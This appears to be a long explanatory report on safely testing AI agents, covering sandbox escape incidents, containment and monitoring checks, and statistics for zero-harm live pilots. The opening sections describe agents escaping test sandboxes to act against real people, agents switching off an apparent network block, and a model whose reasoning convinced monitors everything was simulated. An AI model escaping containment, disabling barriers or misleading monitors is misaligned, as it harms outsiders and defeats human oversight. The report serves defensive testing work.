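AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. By the time of its later assessment, Anthropic was testing newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before testing its unreleased models without the usual filters against hacking.

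OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack and paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August it said some research was slowly resuming under new controls, but its largest planned training run remained on hold. It later said it had restarted that run on 28 August. In late September it announced another pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

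Trajectory suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. By then it had admitted several failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent.

Pausing tests protects outsiders only until the tests restart, so the conditions for restarting matter more than the length of the pause. OpenAI has set one such condition that an outside inspector could check, which is that software must monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The OpenAI response leaders who restarted testing in July didn't understand what had already gone wrong. A written condition for restarting might have made them investigate first.

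### Checks before the first run

Before a test begins, someone who didn't build the environment should try to reach systems outside it from the machine the agent will use. The checker can set up a harmless website and try to contact it directly and through every service available to the agent. Anthropic and Irregular could have found their open connection this way in minutes. The checker should repeat the check after every repair or settings change, because OpenAI's rebuilt service stayed secure for at most a few days.

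This simple check wouldn't have found the unknown flaws at OpenAI. A test of a model with strong hacking skills also needs specialists who attack the environment, and a second barrier in case the first one fails. OpenAI says it has since built controls so that breaking into one part of the system doesn't by itself give access to the internet.

Testers should also check the details they invent, because a made-up company may share its name with a real one, as happened to Anthropic. Addresses ending in ".test" avoid this problem because internet standards reserve that ending, so it never leads to a public website. The instructions should state which systems the agent may touch. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved within those limits, or give the agent an accepted way to report that it can't find a solution.

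Tests have to be monitored while they are running. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, which detected the outgoing data only after the agents had started acting against real people. The four Anthropic incidents were discovered weeks or months later, although each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A person can't read every step of thousands of runs, so software has to do most of the monitoring.

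Monitoring software shouldn't rely only on the model's explanations. Anthropic tried new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the argument in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A record of network connections doesn't have this weakness. If the test is supposed to be offline, any connection to an outside address is an emergency, however the agent explains it.

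The watcher also needs a working way to stop the run. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, which cites Reuters and Bloomberg, describes another OpenAI agent that reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test. Monitoring flagged it within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running for more than two hours. Testers should rehearse the stop with a harmless agent and be able to cut the network connection from outside the agent's machine.

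After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average rate Epoch recorded on 20 October, agents would send about 6,000 requests in that time. It would be safer for software to pause the run immediately and let a person decide whether it can continue. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. False alarms would then interrupt more tests, but those interruptions wouldn't harm outsiders.

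Finally, the tester needs a list of people to notify, with someone on duty who has permission to contact them. The list should include the tester's security team, any partner that runs the environment, the model's developer and the main online services an agent might misuse. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what AISI's agents had left behind and notify the users those agents had contacted. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, except for one that it still hadn't reached by 30 July.

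Even a few days' delay can harm the victim. Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing that the attacker was a test. Willison reports that the commercial AI models Hugging Face tried to use refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It had to switch to a model running on its own machines. If a test needs internet access, the tester should send the agents' traffic through addresses that clearly belong to the tester and have a contact telephone number that someone answers even at night.

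### Do the cases discredit sandboxes?

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape from their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent escapes. OpenAI's case is good evidence for this view, because the company had tested its sandbox and its agents still got out by combining several unknown flaws. As models get better at finding such flaws, sandboxes that contained earlier models may no longer be enough.

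TecnoAndroid also reports that in Trajectory's experiments, some agents working in an environment with no network found what looked like a control for the block on connections. They switched it off in all three complete runs. The control was fake, so the result shows that the agents were willing to remove a barrier, but not that they could have defeated a real one.

In other cases, Anthropic's agents went through a connection that should have been closed, and AISI's agents used one that AISI had opened for them. A properly offline sandbox would probably have protected outsiders in both, so these cases don't show that sandboxes are useless. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* draws a similar lesson from the Epoch case, recommending full isolation and a search for weaknesses that an agent could exploit.

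The public record also leaves out most tests that stay isolated, because they rarely make the news. Anthropic searched 481 million records and found only seven runs this serious. The company did the search itself and used Claude to review the records that a first scan had flagged. Even if the search missed several, such incidents seem to have been rare among Anthropic's tests.

The cases are a stronger argument for checking sandboxes independently than for abandoning them. But checking isn't enough when a model can find and exploit new flaws, because even a careful inspection can't rule out a weakness that nobody has discovered. Testers of such a model should assume that any single barrier may fail. They also need live monitoring and a model that stops when it reaches something real. Newer models still need work on stopping. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos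 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

An agent that sorts invented files on a practice desktop is much less dangerous, because nobody has told it to attack anything. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI reports no clear sign of it outside tests. The tester should still confirm that the practice email account can't send real messages. If it can, the tester should fix the environment before starting the agent, since moving the test to a volunteer's laptop would only expose more people.

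## What a live test's numbers can prove

Suppose a developer tests its desktop-tidying agent on 1,000 volunteers, who each use it for 20 sessions. Nobody reports serious harm, which the developer has defined as permanently losing an important file or sending private information to the wrong person. The developer expects ten million sessions in the year after a general release, and wants to know whether 20,000 sessions with no reported serious harm are enough to justify that release. The same arithmetic applies to any live test that ends with a count of zero. Kumar and colleagues warn that collections of incidents cannot give failure rates, but a live test can, because the developer knows how many sessions took place.

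### The rule of three

An agent that never does serious harm would produce a clean record, but so would a slightly dangerous one that got lucky. Let p be the chance of serious harm in one session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
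2. Take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. For the pilot it gives 3/20,000, or 1.5 harms in 10,000 sessions. If the true rate were any higher, a pilot of this size would have less than a 5% chance of recording no harms. At that rate, ten million sessions would cause 1,500 harms, but the rule doesn't predict that the true rate is this high.

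*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who claimed that nobody had died or suffered complications in their series of keyhole operations.

The formula also gives the chance that the pilot would reveal a particular failure at least once.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 20,000 sessions reveal it | Cases in ten million sessions |
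|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 sessions | Almost 100% | 10,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 86% | 1,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 18% | 100 |
| Once in a million | 2% | 10 |

A developer would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Smaller tests prove much less. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on software that holds an agent's actions for human approval, calculates that ten clean approvals in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%.

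All these figures depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies a failure rate by the expected number of requests, but uses three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest adds gibberish and failures to refuse. The developer should write down its definition before the pilot, because afterwards it will be tempted to reclassify a lost file as a minor problem.

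### Twenty sessions with the same person

The rule of three assumes independent sessions, but the pilot runs 20 sessions on each volunteer's desktop. If a desktop contains nothing that confuses the agent, all 20 will probably go well, and the developer learns little after the first few. Repeated attempts at the same task in ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday errands, weren't independent either, because success depended heavily on the task.

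Statisticians allow for this with a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's sessions. The correlation is 0 if one person's sessions are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if they all turn out the same way. With 20 sessions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The pilot then provides only as much information as about 4,170 independent sessions, and the upper bound rises to about 7 in 10,000.

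The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. A developer could estimate the real correlation from common mistakes, such as misfiled documents, although serious failures may cluster differently. The correction is also approximate when the count is zero. Counting people instead of sessions avoids both problems. If none of 1,000 volunteers suffered harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 for the share of similar people who would suffer harm in 20 sessions. If harms cluster, they fall on fewer people, some of whom are harmed repeatedly.

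A pilot with 20,000 people and one session each would bring the bound back down to 1.5 in 10,000. But it would expose 20 times as many people and couldn't show what happens after the agent has been rearranging the same desktop for a month. Studies of released products can more easily spread their sessions across many people. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

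Developers' published safety scores raise the same difficulty. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines results of zero or nearly zero from several companies. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model had attempted up to 30 times each, so readers can't treat either number as a count of independent trials. A 0% reported without a denominator may not mean exactly zero. Anthropic did give a denominator for Opus 5, reporting zero across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of real attacks, which they aren't, the rule of three would allow an attack success rate as high as 2.3%.

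### Harm that nobody reports

So far the developer has assumed that volunteers notice every serious harm. If they notice only half, the upper bound on the true rate doubles.

| Assumption | Upper bound | Harms this would allow in ten million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions, all harm noticed | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Correlation of 0.2 within each person's sessions | 7.2 in 10,000 | 7,200 |
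| The same correlation, and half of all harm noticed | 14.4 in 10,000 | 14,400 |

The developer's bound has gone from one harm in about 6,700 sessions to one in about 700, even though no new events occurred.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of no adverse events how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of agents on users' desktops, where someone who loses a tax document in June may not look for it until spring.

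The developer can measure how much volunteers notice by planting harmless mistakes, such as moving a dummy file that the volunteer has agreed to look after, and counting how many they report. It can also have software compare each desktop with its backup when the pilot ends, and again three months later. This would find most missing files even if the volunteer hadn't noticed, but it wouldn't find a leaked password.

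### What happened during the sessions

A session in which the agent only reads files counts towards the 20,000 but provides no evidence about deletions. The developer should therefore also count the actions that could have caused serious harm. These may be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% irreversible. Anthropic's later study found that people typically make about four requests in a Claude Code session, and each sets off about ten actions.

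If the desktop agent behaved similarly, the pilot would contain 800,000 actions, of which about 6,400 would be irreversible. If none of those caused serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 5 in 10,000 irreversible actions, before any correction for clustering or unnoticed harm. These figures come from different products, used largely for programming, so the developer should calculate its own from the pilot's logs. The rate per irreversible action will be more useful than the rate per session if the released agent deletes files or sends email more often than the pilot version did.

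Long runs are also scarce. In early January 2026, a typical turn in Claude Code, the work between one user message and the next, lasted about 45 seconds. Only about one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. The pilot's 80,000 turns would include about 80 that long. Even if all 80 went well, by the rule of three the true rate of harm in turns of that length could still be almost 4%. Long runs matter because OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox.

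Supervision can also make an agent look safer than it is. About 73% of the tool calls in the autonomy study appeared to have a person involved in some way, and Anthropic thinks the true share is lower. If volunteers refused the agent's dangerous actions, the absence of harm is partly evidence of their care. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* acknowledges that a record of approved actions can't show how often the agent would fail without a reviewer. The developer can at least log each dangerous action that a volunteer refused and count it as a failure of the agent. If the developer plans to release a version that asks for approval less often, that count is more relevant than the number of harms.

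### Volunteers, updates and attackers

Volunteers usually differ from later users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), a review of drug-safety research, describes how people who are unusually careful about their health, or unusually ill, may be more likely to join a study. A pilot of a desktop agent could attract careful people with good backups, or people whose files are so disorganized that they are willing to try an untested tool.

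The expertise of a live test's users can skew its results. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, against 5–7% for everyone else. A pilot full of experts would therefore probably overstate how useful the agent will be to the public. It wouldn't necessarily understate the danger, because experts' requests gave the agent more chances to do damage, setting off about 12 actions each, against about five for novices' requests. The study didn't observe what happened after the sessions, so it can't show whether experts' sessions led to more damage.

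The developer should recruit novices deliberately and report their results separately. If only 100 of the 1,000 volunteers are novices and none suffers harm, up to 3% of novices could still suffer harm within 20 sessions.

Updates during the pilot also weaken the result. If the developer replaces the model after each volunteer's tenth session, only 10,000 sessions involve the version it will release, and the simplest bound doubles to 3 in 10,000. A small button fix may not matter, but a new model or a new rule for approvals does. The mix of users can also change quickly. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers may help explain why its longest turns got shorter.

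A pilot in which nobody tried to hijack the agent is no evidence that it would resist hijacking, and no statistical correction can account for attackers who start later. The rule of three assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, but criminals choose when to attack and repeat whatever works.

### Comparing two versions at random

The pilot has no comparison group. People misplace and delete files without an agent's help, so if a volunteer loses something, the developer may not know whether the agent caused it. Drug researchers often face this problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added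 a comparison group of similar size that hadn't received it.

For an agent, the most practical comparison is between the current version and a new one. The developer randomly assigns 500 volunteers to each and keeps them on that version throughout, because a desktop rearranged by one version is no longer a fair test of the other. Both groups then use the agent in the same season, encounter the same websites and contain, on average, the same mix of people. Random assignment would have helped explain Anthropic's finding that serious harm was less common in auto mode than with manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users could partly explain the result.

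A randomised pilot can show that an agent has become more accurate, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the agent has become more dangerous, because serious harm is so rare. Suppose the old version misfiles something in 10% of sessions and the new one in 5%. With a design effect of 4.8, the developer needs about 2,100 sessions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it has 10,000. For the same chance of detecting a doubling of serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 sessions, it would need about 235,000 sessions per version, even if they were all independent.

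Hammad and colleagues also warn that randomised trials can go wrong after they start. If the people who have the worst experiences drop out, the remaining users make the new version look better than it is, so the developer should follow up everyone it originally assigned. And if only the new version has a monitor that detects missing files, that version may appear to lose more files because the monitor finds them.

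Random assignment is unethical if the developer has good reason to believe that one version is much more dangerous. For example, the developer shouldn't give half the volunteers an agent without a sandbox to find out how many lose data. It can study that question on invented files, as Anthropic did when it slipped dangerous commands into the approval requests of paid testers. A live comparison is justified when both versions are acceptable on current evidence, volunteers know they will be assigned one at random, and the developer will stop early if one proves clearly worse.

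### When to stop testing

The rule of three applies to failures that the developer has defined in advance. The developer may also want to know how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 200 kinds of minor mistake each occurred only once in the pilot's 20,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 200/20,000, or 1%.

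That estimate works for a test of fixed length, but developers like to check results every week and stop when the results look good enough. Each check adds another chance that a lucky result will mislead them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that remains valid however often the developer checks. In effect, an imaginary gambler bets repeatedly that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen level. The gambler gains a little from each session without a new kind of failure and loses money when one appears. Testing can stop when the gambler has 20 times the starting money, because luck would produce such a gain at most 5% of the time.

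One test of the method used real sessions with coding agents, whose failures software had sorted into 538 kinds. To show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average when every label was correct. When an automatic labeller did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions. A 10% chance is far too high if the unknown failure could wipe a disk, and a stricter limit would require more sessions.

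Li and colleagues' method can also correct for differences between testers' tasks and later users' tasks, but only if the developer knows what those differences are. That assumption is reasonable when the developer chooses the test tasks. In a pilot where volunteers bring their own tasks, the developer would have to guess what the public will ask for.

Restarting a pilot after each accident can also produce a misleading result. Suppose the true rate of serious harm is 1.5 in 10,000 sessions, and after each accident the developer makes a fix that has no effect and starts counting again. Each new pilot of 20,000 independent sessions has a 5% chance of showing no serious harm, so ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean pilot. Anyone evaluating a clean pilot should ask how many pilots came before it.

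### Rules that take severity into account

A developer that only counts failures would treat ten misfiled invoices as worse than one lost wedding album. It should decide before the pilot how to respond to each level of harm. The thresholds below are examples for the desktop agent.

| Harm | During the pilot | Before expanding |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice in the wrong folder | Continue and track the rate | The rate is no worse than the current version's |
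| A deleted contract that the backup restores | Pause for that volunteer, and for everyone after a second case with the same cause | The corrected upper bound is below 1 in 200 sessions |
| Photographs lost for good, or a private document sent to a client | Pause for everyone after one case | The developer has reproduced the cause, fixed it and reduced the agent's access |
| Malicious links sent to all the volunteers' contacts | Software disconnects every agent at once | The agent can no longer send messages to many people without a separate check |

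The last two rows rely on access limits because clean sessions are weak evidence about rare disasters. To bring the bound for permanent loss below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 clean sessions if they were independent, or 288,000 with the clustering and unnoticed harm assumed earlier. Removing the agent's ability to delete the only copy is much easier.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* applies similar reasoning to individual actions. It proposes requiring 29 clean approvals in a row before an agent may edit documentation unsupervised, and 149 before it may change business logic. These thresholds correspond to tolerated failure rates of 10% and 2%. For 13 kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to credentials, no number of clean approvals is enough to let the agent act unsupervised. The software described in the paper still uses a flat threshold of ten for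 the actions it can approve.

A low failure rate per action can also add up. If an agent fails in 0.5% of actions, 1,000 unsupervised actions will cause five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. A developer should therefore decide how many harms it could tolerate and remedy in a month, then calculate the number of users from that.

Making that decision from the upper bound alone would be a mistake. The fully corrected bound allows for about 29 serious harms in a repeat of the same pilot, so a developer who took it literally might rule out almost all further testing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that such bounds can lead to poor decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". The developer can instead start with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before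 the test, and update it with the results. Even a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average estimate about a third as high as the bound.

A prior can also include evidence from isolated tests, which the rule of three ignores. But an optimistic developer could choose a prior that makes almost any agent look safe, so developers should publish the prior before the pilot begins and show how the conclusion changes under a more pessimistic one.

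*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a broader standard for release. It scores four kinds of evidence from 0 to 100: how the agent behaved in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, compliance with rules, and whether somebody can monitor and stop it. The overall score is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, so one weak area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, three scores of 95 and one of 20 average 76 but combine to 64. Missing evidence and some findings, such as a critical safety failure, block release regardless of the overall score.

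The blocks are the most useful part, because they stop a good average from hiding an unacceptable fault. The total score is harder to trust, because Bousetouane works for the company that makes the tool that calculates it, and validated it by checking whether it predicted failures in the tool's own tests. That check doesn't show whether agents with high scores do less harm to real users.

### Combining isolated and live results

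The rate of harm from a known danger is the share of sessions in which the danger arises, multiplied by the agent's failure rate when it does. Live use is better for estimating how often the danger arises, and isolated tests are better for estimating the failure rate.

Junctions are the Windows folders that led Craig's agent into his live files. Suppose the logs show that 100 of the pilot's 20,000 sessions, or 0.5%, involved a junction, and that none of them caused harm. Based on those 100 sessions alone, the upper bound on the failure rate with junctions is 3%. If the developer then builds 600 different practice desktops with junctions and the agent handles them all safely, the bound falls to 0.5%. Multiplying that by the 0.5% of sessions that involve junctions gives at most 250 harms in ten million sessions, compared with 1,500 using the live sessions alone.

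Multiplying the two numbers works only if the practice desktops resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way on both. The second condition is becoming harder to check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. The developer can compare the steps the agent took around junctions in the pilot with those it took on the practice desktops. If the steps differ, the developer shouldn't multiply the numbers.

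Near misses can add evidence. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely individual requests are to produce a bad response, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to a much larger number of requests. For an agent, the developer could rerun the pilot's most worrying sessions hundreds of times on copied desktops. A session that ended well in the pilot may end badly in one rerun out of 50. The forecast still depends on future requests resembling those in the sample.

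| Claim | What isolated tests contribute | What live use contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can leak a password | One failure proves it | Nothing further is necessary |
| The new version makes fewer common mistakes | Both versions on the same tasks | A randomised comparison with real users |
| A known danger rarely causes harm | How often the agent fails when it meets the danger | How often users meet it |
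| Users catch serious mistakes | Planted mistakes in invented files | Whether people stay attentive after weeks of use |
| Serious harm of any kind is rare | A search for dangers that the pilot never met | A corrected count of harms, with the number of sessions and people |
| The agent resists attackers | Repeated attempts by skilled outsiders | A count of real attacks, including those that failed |

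Every claim except the first needs both kinds of evidence. The last also needs continued monitoring, because neither set of results will include attacks invented after the release.
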